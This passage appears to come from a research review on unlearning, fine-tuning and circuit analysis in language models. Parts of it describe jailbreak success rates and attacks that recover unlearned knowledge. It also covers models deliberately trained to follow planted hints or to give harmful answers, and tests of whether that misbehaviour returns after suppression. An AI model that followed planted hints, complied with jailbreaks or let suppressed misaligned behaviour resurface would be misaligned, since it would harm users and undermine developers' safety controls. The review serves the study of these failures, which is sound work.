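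Chen and colleagues also used an unlearned model's output probabilities to identify whether a prompt belonged to the removed subject, with more than 70% accuracy. An outsider could use this method to learn which subject the developer had tried to remove, but not to recover the information the model once held about it.

### Measuring residual knowledge

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, come closer to measuring a remnant. They compare how the original and unlearned models represent the same text. Let B be the original model's activation at its final hidden layer, U the unlearned model's, and Y a label for whether the text belongs to the set the model was supposed to forget. The mutual information I(Y; B) is the number of bits by which knowing B reduces our uncertainty about Y. It splits into two parts, as does I(Y; U):

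I(Y; B) = information only in B + shared information

I(Y; U) = information only in U + shared information

Goel and colleagues call the information found only in B *unlearned knowledge* and the shared information *residual knowledge*. They estimate the shared part as follows:

1. Train one linear classifier to predict Y from B and another to predict it from U.
2. Penalise the two classifiers for giving different predictions on the same text.
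3. Subtract their average prediction loss from H(Y), the uncertainty about Y before seeing any activation.

If half the texts belong to the forget set, H(Y) is 1 bit. If both classifiers always give the right label a probability of 0.8, their loss is log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 bits, which leaves 0.68 bits of residual knowledge. If they can do no better than 0.5, their loss is 1 bit and the residual knowledge is 0 bits.

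The main tests used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors whose profiles the model first learns and then partly unlearns. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *Forget quality* measures how closely the unlearned model's outputs match those of a model trained without the forgotten data.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) |
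|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained without the data | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

The last row matters most because it tests a model that never saw the forgotten profiles. A classifier might tell the two sets of authors apart by some difference in the texts themselves, but then it would also work on this model. It detects almost no difference there, so the difference it detects elsewhere depends on the model's training history. Two unlearning methods can also score the same on outputs while leaving different amounts of knowledge in the model. In a Gemma model, NPO and SimNPO both reached a forget quality of 0.73, but NPO left 0.23 bits of residual knowledge and SimNPO left 0.13.

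The exact values are less reliable than the ranking. Unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to I(Y; B), which depends only on the original model, so the sum should be the same for every method. But in the table it ranges from 0.63 for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU.

The method could also count a side effect of unlearning as residual knowledge. Unlearning might erase every fact about the forgotten authors but make the model's activations abnormal whenever it reads about them. One classifier could then recognise those texts in the original model by their familiarity, and the other could recognise them in the unlearned model by the abnormality. Their predictions would agree, so the method would record the information as shared. Comparison with the retrained model can't rule this out, because that model never went through unlearning. The problem may be small at the final layer, since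 RMU deliberately disturbs activations on forget texts and still has the lowest score. Applying each unlearning method to the retrained model would settle the question.

Even without that problem, Y only records whether a text was in the forget set. A classifier that predicts Y well can detect that the model was trained on an author's profile, but not whether the model can still recall the author's birthplace. The model also may not use the information that the classifier decodes.

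Residual knowledge correlates with one kind of latent influence, how well forgotten material can be recovered. Goel and colleagues tried to recover it by training the unlearned models further and by altering their activations. Residual knowledge correlated with the success of these attacks at 0.45 to 0.71, depending on the model and the kind of attack. Results from a standard test of whether a text was in the training data correlated less strongly with success, at 0.24 to 0.51. Unlearning methods differ in many ways besides the residual knowledge they leave, so the correlation doesn't show that residual knowledge makes recovery possible.

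They also used the two classifiers as a filter. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the classifiers give to "forget set", the risk score of a prompt is

½ (p₁ + p₂) × (1 − |p₁ − p₂|)

A prompt with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85 scores 0.82, while one with 0.95 and 0.17 scores only 0.12 because the information seems to be gone from the unlearned model. Declining to answer high-scoring prompts hides the remaining information without removing it. This filter raised the RMU model's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83, compared with 0.77 for a filter based on the model's general uncertainty.

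### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific dataset. It often makes the model lose abilities that nobody meant to remove. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) are usually cited for the view that such abilities tend to survive. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) summarises their result as showing that, in controlled settings, fine-tuning wraps capabilities instead of removing them. A *wrapper* is a relatively small change that keeps an ability from showing in the output but leaves the machinery behind it in place.

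Sheikh's own experiments tested mathematical reasoning in Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which solved 94.7% of 221 competition problems before further training. Sheikh then trained *adapters*, small sets of added weights that change the model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. The "drilled" adapter was trained on 579 of the model's own correct solutions about eight times each, and the "once-trained" adapter on 4,480 different solutions once each, in the same number of updates. With either adapter, the model still solved about 95% of the test problems.

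The drilled and once-trained models' scores diverged when Sheikh trained both on something else. Twenty updates on everyday instructions, at three times the earlier learning rate, lowered the drilled model's score to 59.3%. Twenty updates on puzzles with bare answers, which reward answering without reasoning, lowered it to 22.5%. The once-trained model stayed near 95% in both cases. A model that revisited the drilled problems equally often but saw a new solution each time also stayed near 95%, which suggests that the repeated texts caused the drop, not the small number of problems.

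In these tests, Sheikh started each response with the marker that opens the model's reasoning. After the instruction stage, both models had stopped reasoning on their own, which hid most of the difference between them. Their accuracies were 9.7 points apart without the marker and 35.4 points apart with it.

Sheikh then tried three ways to restore the drilled model's accuracy and preregistered how to interpret each result. The table shows how much of the gap to the once-trained model each method closed.

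| Attempt | After instructions | After bare answers | Rule registered in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append "Wait" when the model stops too early | 41% | 6.5% | If at least half the loss remains, the competence is lost |
| Five updates of reasoning training on new problems | 98% | Nearly as much | If at least three quarters of the gap closes, the reasoning was suppressed |
| Twenty updates on the format of reasoning, with almost no mathematics | 98% | 97% | If more than half the gap closes, drop the claim that more than a habit was lost |

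The results of nudging the model met the registered criterion for lost competence, but brief training then overturned that conclusion. Failing to bring out an ability by prompting is therefore weak evidence that it is gone. The format-only result is the most informative of the three, because chat responses with almost no mathematics could hardly have taught the model to solve competition problems.

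The adapters make recovery easier than it might be elsewhere, because the original weights never changed. The original model's ability was still there, and relearning only had to stop the adapter from interfering with it. Sheikh acknowledges that this made recovery possible in principle, and that relearning may take more training when all the weights have been changed. The damage also varied widely. In repeated runs and with other drilled problems, the instruction stage lowered the drilled model's score by between 12.6 and 61.1 points more than the once-trained model's.

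The drilled model had a measurable trace before anything went wrong. It assigned the original model's own solutions about 10% less probability per token, mostly because it put too much probability on tokens the original already preferred. But when Sheikh produced three quarters of this shift without repeating any text, the resulting model was not fragile. The trace can therefore identify a drilled model, but it does not explain why the model is fragile.

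### Safety behaviour after reasoning training

Models trained to reason at length often comply with harmful requests that ordinary chat models refuse. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that reasoning training masks the earlier safety mechanism rather than removing it. They studied two small models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. On the benchmark JailbreakBench, the models gave harmful responses to 33% and 45% of requests.

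Adding safety reminders or examples of refusals to the prompt lowered the rates to between 17% and 27% for the Llama-based model and between 23% and 34% for the Qwen-based one, but it also reduced accuracy on school-level maths problems by 5 to 13 points. Li and colleagues therefore suspected that reasoning and safety compete. To test this, they removed the weights that ranked highest in importance for reasoning data, except those that also mattered for a set of safe responses. This made harmful responses clearly rarer, while removing a random 20% of the weights made no difference.

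These results have other explanations. A model that follows instructions may refuse more often when the prompt tells it to, whether or not it has a safety mechanism of its own. Removing the parts that matter for reasoning could also leave a model less able to write a detailed harmful answer. Li and colleagues also chose how much to remove by checking safety on JailbreakBench, one of the two benchmarks on which they report the improvement.

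Reasoning training may have had no original safety mechanism to mask in the R1-based series, because Li and colleagues describe these models as not trained from safety-aligned models. OpenThinker-7B is a better test case because it comes from an aligned chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It gave harmful responses to 43% of the JailbreakBench requests. Li and colleagues then trained a small adapter to make its activations on harmful prompts resemble those of a version without the reasoning-related weights. The harmful response rate fell to 0%, and maths accuracy fell from 93% to 91%.

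This repair is useful, but the adapter was trained for 300 updates on harmful prompts, which could have reactivated an old mechanism or built a new one. The same method worked on the R1-based models, which may never have had the old mechanism, so its success on OpenThinker-7B is not good evidence that the old mechanism survived.

### Suppression that lasts

Developers may also want a behaviour to stay suppressed. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, taught models to misbehave, trained the behaviour away, and then trained the models again to see whether it returned. One model learned to follow planted hints to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. Training another on insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

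They compared several ways to suppress the behaviour. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate good answers. *GRPO*, a form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their own method, *PEARL*, extends GRPO by also starting some answers partway through a bad response, so the model practises recovering after it has begun to misbehave.

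The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B switched from a right answer to the hinted wrong one. Before suppression, the rate was 70.3%.

| Method | After suppression | After 2,000 examples of the bad behaviour | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

After SFT or GRPO, even unrelated reasoning data roughly doubled the rate at which the model switched to the hinted answer. The later training may have moved it back towards its original behaviour rather than revived the planted one, since the model had switched 26.1% of the time before He and colleagues taught it anything.

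The methods differed more with the insecure-code model. After another 18,000 insecure-code examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 3.8% to 14.8% for SFT and from 3.2% to 6.3% for GRPO, but stayed below 2% for PEARL. Unrelated reasoning data had almost no effect. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, SFT held up better than PEARL against 2,000 examples of hint-following, perhaps because SFT's training examples targeted the hint directly.

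The suppression could last because PEARL erased the old mechanism, or because PEARL left it in place and added a second one that further training on insecure code doesn't undo.

### What fast relearning can show

Most of these studies rely on some form of *relearning test*. The researcher briefly trains the model on the missing ability, or on something related, and treats fast recovery as a sign that the ability had survived. But a model that never had the ability might also learn it quickly.

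A small hypothetical model illustrates when the test works. It stores 100 facts and answers question i with strength g × wᵢ, where wᵢ stores fact i and g is a gate shared by all the facts. Before later training, g and every wᵢ equal 1. Later training can stop the model from answering by closing the gate or by deleting the facts. We then retrain the model on ten of the facts.

| State before retraining | The ten retrained facts | The other 90 |
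|---|---|---|
| Gate closed (g = 0, every wᵢ = 1) | Return | Return almost fully |
| Facts deleted (g = 1, every wᵢ = 0) | Return | Stay at zero |

If a model stops producing 100 unrelated facts and is then retrained on ten of them, it will recall those ten whether they had been suppressed or erased. The other 90 come back only if they were still stored, because retraining on ten facts can undo the suppression but contains no information about the rest. For unrelated facts, researchers can therefore distinguish suppression from erasure by testing the model on facts left out of the retraining.

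This doesn't work as well for a general ability. Practice on some maths problems can teach a method that carries over to others, so improvement on new problems could still be new learning. The test therefore needs a *baseline*, a model with the same architecture and similar general skill that never had the ability. Both models should go through the same retraining, and only the amount by which the suppressed model recovers faster than the baseline counts as evidence that something survived.

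The studies in this section differ in how close they come to this.

| Study | Comparison | A model that never had the ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Original model against unlearned model | No |
| Goel and colleagues | Model retrained without the forgotten data | Yes, for reading traces |
| Sheikh | Once-trained model that kept its reasoning | No, but the format-only training does part of the same job |
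| Li and colleagues | Random removal of weights, other safety training | No |
| He and colleagues | Apparently the base model trained on the same insecure code | Probably |

Sheikh's once-trained model barely improved during the reasoning training, which shows that this training did little for a model that still had the skill. The result doesn't show how fast a model without the skill would have learned it. Another task in the same paper could provide that comparison. The base model solved only 0.2% of five-digit multiplications in base 7 within a fixed token limit, and training raised this to between 38% and 66%. The harsh instruction stage then wiped out the skill. Retraining those models alongside the untrained base model could show whether they learn it faster.

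He and colleagues label the likely baseline "base organism" in some tables and "base" in others, so its history isn't certain. According to one AI judge, its rate of harmful answers starts at 1.4%, as expected of a model that had never learned the behaviour, and rises to 30% after 18,000 insecure-code examples. The suppressed SFT model's rate rises from 8% to 13% over the same training. If the row is the baseline it appears to be, the suppressed model picked up the behaviour less readily than a model learning it for the first time. The comparison is less clear after only 500 examples, when a different judge rates 14% of the SFT model's answers as harmful and 6% of the baseline's, which would suggest that the suppressed model had a head start.

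The hint-following results agree with those from the long insecure-code runs. The original model reached 70.3% after training on 2,000 examples, most of them with hints, while the suppressed models reached only 22% to 36% after the same number, although the two rounds of training may have differed in other respects. The return of a behaviour under retraining is therefore not enough to show latent influence. Slow relearning doesn't show that the behaviour was deleted either, because the suppression may have made the model less responsive to this kind of training.

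### What activation differences reveal

Researchers can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning without retraining it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that other researchers had fine-tuned, or that they had fine-tuned themselves, for a narrow purpose, such as believing a set of false facts about baking. They did this without using the fine-tuning data:

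1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.
2. At a middle layer, subtract the original's activation from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens.
3. Average the differences at each position.
4. Translate the averages into tokens, or add them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes and see what the text is about.

Training only on number sequences had given one model a preference for cats. Its activation difference translated into tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web text had nothing to do with cats. Minder and colleagues gave an AI agent results like these and asked it to work out what each model had trained on. After asking the models five questions, the agent identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation differences did so in 39% of cases,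 even with 50 questions.

The difference also affects the output. In three small models, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the difference direction with the original model's. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, but two became better at predicting ordinary web text, which suggests that the models had overfitted by treating all text as if it belonged to their narrow subject.

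The trace is much weaker after broader training. Ordinary chat training left little or none. Adding one sample of unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning samples reduced the trace substantially, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. In one Llama model, the one-to-ten mix also weakened the false facts that the training was supposed to teach.

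Clear as it is, this trace comes from what the new training added. Suppose an old mechanism contributes o to the activation before fine-tuning and still contributes o afterwards, while the new training adds n. The difference is

(o + n) − o = n

An old mechanism that survives unchanged therefore cancels out. If fine-tuning had removed it, the difference would be n − o, but only on text that used to activate it, and random web text may rarely do so. A surviving remnant would be in what the two models share. Goel and colleagues look for this shared part, while Minder and colleagues' subtraction removes it.

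## Whether a trace can be assigned to one circuit

We can call a path discarded only if we know which path the model uses instead. Researchers usually find one circuit for a behaviour and treat everything outside it as the rest of the model. But if several circuits can each produce the behaviour, activity outside the chosen one may belong to an equally good alternative. Three 2026 studies tested this by extracting and comparing many circuits, and reached different conclusions.

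### Two circuits for the same sentences

Automated searches treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are the model's components. An *edge* connects two components if the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges at the level of detail these searches use. The aim is to find a small set of edges that can do the task when the others are ablated.

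Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such sets on the name-completion task. They set every edge outside the circuit to zero, so the circuit had to perform the task alone. They call a circuit that passes this test a *sheaf*. After finding one sheaf, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

This gave two sheaves of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name higher on every test sentence, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. Without the penalty, two searches that differed only in their random seed gave sheaves with an overlap of 18.5%. When Chen and colleagues ran 20 penalised searches, only 11 edges appeared in every sheaf, although the average sheaf had about 930 edges and an accuracy of 99.6%.

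They call an edge overlap of 4.1% close to chance, but the sheaves share twice the roughly 46 edges that two random sets of the same sizes would share. The sheaves overlap much more in their components, at 64.2%, though each sheaf includes about 70% of all components, so two random selections of that size would already overlap by about 54%.

Chen and colleagues' experiments don't establish their conclusion that the sheaves are alternative mechanisms that, unlike backup heads, all operate in the normal model. The experiments show that a sheaf can do the task when the rest of the model is silenced, but not that it does so in an ordinary run. When they removed the first sheaf from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though 93% of the second sheaf's edges remained. If the second sheaf were an independent working route, much of the accuracy should have survived.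 Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both sheaves, or the remaining components interfere.

### Three edges that nearly suffice

The 11 edges common to all 20 sheaves produce the right name more than 90% of the time on their own, and three of them alone do so 86.7% of the time. These three connect the embeddings to the first MLP, the first MLP to the values of head 10.7, and head 10.7 to the output.

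Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally lowers the score of "Mary", so it is odd to find it in a circuit that produces "Mary". A likely explanation, which Chen and colleagues don't discuss, is that the three edges give the head no information about where to attend. The head should then attend evenly to the whole sentence and lower the score of every name in it. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "John" would lose more. If this is right, the three-edge sheaf gets the answer by counting names, which the head doesn't do in a normal run. The sheaf would then resemble the hidden pathways that subspace patching can activate.

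Chen and colleagues also removed these edges from the otherwise intact model. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher when they removed any one edge, but fell to about 31% when they removed any two. If the edges mattered only as a chain, removing one would break the chain and removing a second would change nothing. The edges must therefore interact in some other way, which testing them one at a time would have missed.

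Searches still produced accurate circuits without any of the three edges, but only when they were run separately on sentences with each order of the names. When the task included both orders, no search that excluded all three edges produced a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. Whether these edges are indispensable therefore depends on whether the two orders count as one task or two.

### What the proof assumes

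Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about circuits with low overlap. The theorem assumes that each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits, regardless of the other edges, and it leaves out normalisation. It also requires a margin between the top two logits. If a circuit shifts every logit by less than half that margin, the top answer stays the same.

The theorem assumes that two low-overlap sets of edges with nearly equal total contributions exist. A supporting argument tries to show that they must, because there are more possible circuits than distinguishable totals. For GPT-2 small, the proof counts 12 × (12 + 1) = 156 removable parts, which allows fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits of any given size. The limit it sets on the number of distinguishable totals is at least

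2^(prompts × logits per prompt)

With two logits per prompt, 78 prompts are enough for this limit to exceed the number of circuits, so the argument no longer applies. Even when it applies, it shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and their agreement with the full model is a separate assumption.

The assumption of fixed contributions also conflicts with the three-edge result, where the effect of removing one edge depends on whether another is present. The proof therefore gives conditions under which alternative circuits would exist, while the evidence that GPT-2 has them comes from the searches.

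### Many samples of one mechanism

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, asked whether circuits that look different also compute different things. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their copying task, the model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and must then produce the target. The words in each sequence came either from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rarer to very common, or from a mixture of the four.

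They extracted circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that removes an edge if ablating it barely changes the output. They used three fresh samples of text for each of the five conditions in each of the five models, which gave 75 circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their edges, and circuits from different bands shared 36.6%. This difference was between 1.3 and 3.2 percentage points in all five models. Word frequency therefore affects which edges ACDC selects, but most of the variation appears even within one frequency band.

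The circuits were much more alike in behavior than in their edges. In Pythia-1.4B, they averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the others. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict common core and the full circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped internal states between runs on different bands. In these four models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both runs used the same band.

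They attribute the variation to redundancy. If either of two edges can carry a signal, ACDC can remove one but must keep the other. Small changes in the text can affect which one it keeps. On this account, an edge outside the chosen circuit may be one that ACDC could equally well have kept.

One of their tests is weaker than it appears. They added the edges described as unique to one band to the edges common to all conditions, and accuracy rose almost equally on every band, by 75.6 points on the original band and 73.3 on the others in Pythia-1.4B. But in every model, this gain matches the entire accuracy gap between the common edges and the full circuit, as we would expect if the added set included all the circuit's remaining edges, many of which other bands share.

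Transfer between bands was also uneven. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two higher-frequency bands scored 71.7% on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the low-frequency circuits, which contain most of the edges that the others use.

To check that their methods could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Direct ablations confirmed that the two tasks used different components in six of these models, and the methods found differences in both structure and function. The failure to find specialised mechanisms for frequency bands is therefore informative, though it covers only connections between whole components.

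### Stable components that serve every task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined whether a circuit stays the same across examples of a task and whether it is specific to that task. They tested five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including name completion, addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest importance scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples.

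The researchers estimated importance with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons as the units. The table gives the median share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers. It also shows how much more accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's.

| Units and method | Share covered by the task's circuit | Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit |
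|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but few of their neurons recur across examples. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results, so the choice of replacement value doesn't explain this pattern.

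For some models, the number of components explains much of the consistency. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so a 10% circuit contains 23. Only 26 of the 234 are MLP blocks, but MLP blocks make up more than 93% of the components in the Gemma models' EAP-IG circuits. Any two circuits made up of 23 of the 26 MLP blocks must share at least 20, whatever the task.

Ablating a component circuit usually hurts performance more than ablating a random set with the same mix of heads and MLPs, so the selected components matter, but this may be because every task needs them. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six EAP-IG circuits are MLP blocks. Addition is a partial exception. Ablating the components that its circuit doesn't share with another task's circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

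### Where the three studies disagree

All three studies measure overlap as the number of shared units divided by the number of units in either circuit, so we can compare their figures.

| Study | What differed between the searches | Unit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Random seed | Edges | 18.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Penalty for reusing edges | Edges | 4.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | Penalty for reusing edges | Components | 64.2% |
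| Bayat Makou and colleagues, Pythia-1.4B | Sample of text | Edges | 38.5% |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues, Pythia-1.4B | Frequency band | Edges | 36.6% |
| Li and Subramani | Scoring method | Components | 23% |
| Li and Subramani, EAP-IG | Task | Components | 56% |

Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks therefore have more in common than an EAP-IG circuit and a RelP circuit for the same task. High consistency within one method doesn't mean another method would find the same circuit.

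Chen and colleagues see competing mechanisms, while Bayat Makou and colleagues see one mechanism that a search can describe in many ways. Part of the disagreement comes from how they define a common core. Chen and colleagues keep only edges that appear in every sheaf. The core also looks inadequate by that standard in Pythia-1.4B, where edges common to all five conditions recover only 14% of the circuits' accuracy. But edges common to at least three conditions recover nearly all of it. Chen and colleagues don't report a core based on a looser threshold like this.

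They also use a lenient measure of success, since a sheaf only has to rank one name above another. With a different search method, *Edge Pruning*, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their edges when they optimized only for choosing the right name, and 34.0% when they optimized for matching the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Many of the alternative circuits may therefore reproduce the choice between two names but not the rest of the model's behavior.

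The evidence favours a single mechanism for the copying task. We don't know whether the same is true of name completion, because Chen and colleagues didn't exchange internal states between their sheaves to test whether the sheaves compute the same thing in the same way.

### The score depends on the ablation

Researchers also disagree about how to score a circuit. To get the score of 87% for their name-completion circuit, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation on whole components outside it and took account of the token positions at which each component was supposed to work. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and changed the test:

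- Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially.
- Using activations from another sentence instead of averages lowered it, although the difference was clear only for whole components.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of following the positions in the circuit, also lowered it.

The edge-level test with specified positions most closely matches the original hypothesis, and its median score was well above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the full model's does, so the omitted connections must, on balance, have reduced the full model's preference for that name, as copy suppression would.

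More detailed tests don't always raise a circuit's score. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all of the copying circuits in Pythia-1.4B. Accuracy was 12% when they kept only those edges, and 85 points higher when they kept every outgoing edge of the components involved. Most of that accuracy came from the additional edges, but a test of whole components would have attributed it to the circuit.

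A circuit's score depends even on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25 = 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave substantially higher scores for the name-completion circuit. They also found wide variation between individual prompts, so a circuit with a good average score may still match the model poorly on many of them.

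Whether a connection belongs to the circuit can depend on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues examined a small compiled transformer that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the characters. Replacing its signal with zeros destroys this information, so the edge seems necessary. Replacing it with the signal from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both inputs, so the edge seems idle. Three search methods had seemed to miss part of the known circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same kind of ablation as the search methods.

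### Optimal ablation

One way to choose a replacement value is *optimal ablation*, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024. Li and Subramani describe it as replacing an activation with the constant that minimises the model's loss. The loss here is the model's average loss when the component always outputs that constant.

For example, a hypothetical component might output +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half. The model's loss is 0 if the next layer receives the right value, 0.2 if it receives the opposite value, and 1.0 if it receives 0, which it never normally does.

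| Replacement | Value | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 0 | 1.0 |
| Optimal | +1 or −1 | 0.1 |

The model's loss can be as low as 0.1 without the component's information. The other 0.9 under zero or mean ablation comes from giving the next layer an unnatural value, so a component that looks vital under mean ablation may contribute very little information.

On the data used to choose it, the optimal constant can't do worse than zero or the mean, since both are constants too. It also can't do worse on average than values from randomly chosen inputs, because their expected loss is an average over many possible constants. A value from a specially matched input might do better, since it may carry information about the right answer.

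Optimal ablation leaves the other ambiguities unresolved. The best constant depends on the prompts and on how we measure loss. Later components can still respond to the replacement, so a backup head may hide the damage. The constant may also directly raise the probability of one answer, particularly if that answer is common in the data. And if two circuits can each do the task, choosing a harmless constant for one doesn't show which one the model normally uses.

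### Interference weights

A connection in the weights that no circuit seems to need may be a remnant of an old path, but it may also result from *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so a component that reads one feature also picks up a little of the others. These unintended connections are called *interference weights*.

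Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions as unit vectors 120° apart. The dot product of any two of these vectors is −0.5. A later unit reads feature 2 by taking the dot product of the residual stream with that feature's vector and setting negative results to zero.

| Active features | Dot product with direction 2 | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

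In the weights, feature 1 appears to suppress feature 2 with a strength of −0.5, although this suppression does nothing useful. The connection halves the reading of feature 2 when both features are active, but has no effect on the output when only feature 1 is active. If the two rarely occur together, there is little training pressure to remove the connection.

In a larger model, each interference weight is smaller, but there are many more of them. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and two random unit vectors in that space typically have a dot product of about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036 in magnitude. If the model stored 16,384 features in random directions, each feature would have a dot product larger than 0.1 in magnitude with about 90 others by chance. Trained directions aren't random, so this only illustrates why a visible connection is weak evidence of a former circuit.

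To tell interference from useful suppression, an experimenter can cancel only that connection and measure the model's error on ordinary text. In the example, this means adding 0.5 back to the reading of feature 2 whenever feature 1 is active. The error should rise if the suppression was useful, and stay the same or fall if the connection was only interference. Interference can therefore have active influence, in the sense used so far, without being part of any mechanism for the task.

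### An effect of 0.3 logits after ablation

Suppose a model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 2.0 logits. One search finds a circuit of heads A and S, and another finds a circuit of heads B and S. When we ablate A and S at every position, a preference of 0.3 logits remains, which can't be left over from the original outputs of A and S.

Because the two circuits share head S, it is hard to say which one we have tested. Ablating A and S disables the first circuit, but it also removes S from the second. We should therefore ablate A alone. If the preference stays near 2.0, S and B can produce it together without A. If it falls sharply, the second circuit can't replace the first. Ablating B alone tests whether the first circuit can replace the second.

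There are at least four explanations for the 0.3 itself:

- B adds 0.3 without any help from S, and does so in the intact model too.
- B is a backup that adds nothing in the intact model and 0.3 after the ablation.
- The replacement values for A and S favour "Mary" by 0.3.
- Another component, C, which is in neither circuit, adds 0.3 in both runs.

Three further runs distinguish between the explanations. In each, we hold the final normalisation fixed so that rescaling can't change the result. The table shows the preference each explanation predicts.

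| Source of the 0.3 | A, S and B all ablated | A and S ablated, B frozen at its intact output | A and S given values that favour neither name |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, already active | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B, as a backup | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Replacement values | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each explanation predicts a different row, whereas the original ablation gives 0.3 under all of them. The predictions assume that only one explanation is true and that nothing else responds to the additional changes. For example, if ablating all three heads leaves 0.1, B may account for 0.2 of the effect, or it may account for all 0.3 while another backup restores 0.1. Ablating the remaining components one at a time, with the three heads still ablated, would help find such a backup, but it could miss two backups that each compensate for the loss of the other.

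If the results point to C, we still have to find out what C is. Ablating it during unrelated tasks would show whether it is general machinery of the kind Li and Subramani found. Cancelling its connection to the output and measuring the error on ordinary text would test for interference. We should also look at individual prompts, because an average of 0.3 could come from a preference of 3.0 on one prompt in ten and none on the rest. In that case, C might belong to a circuit that handles only those prompts.
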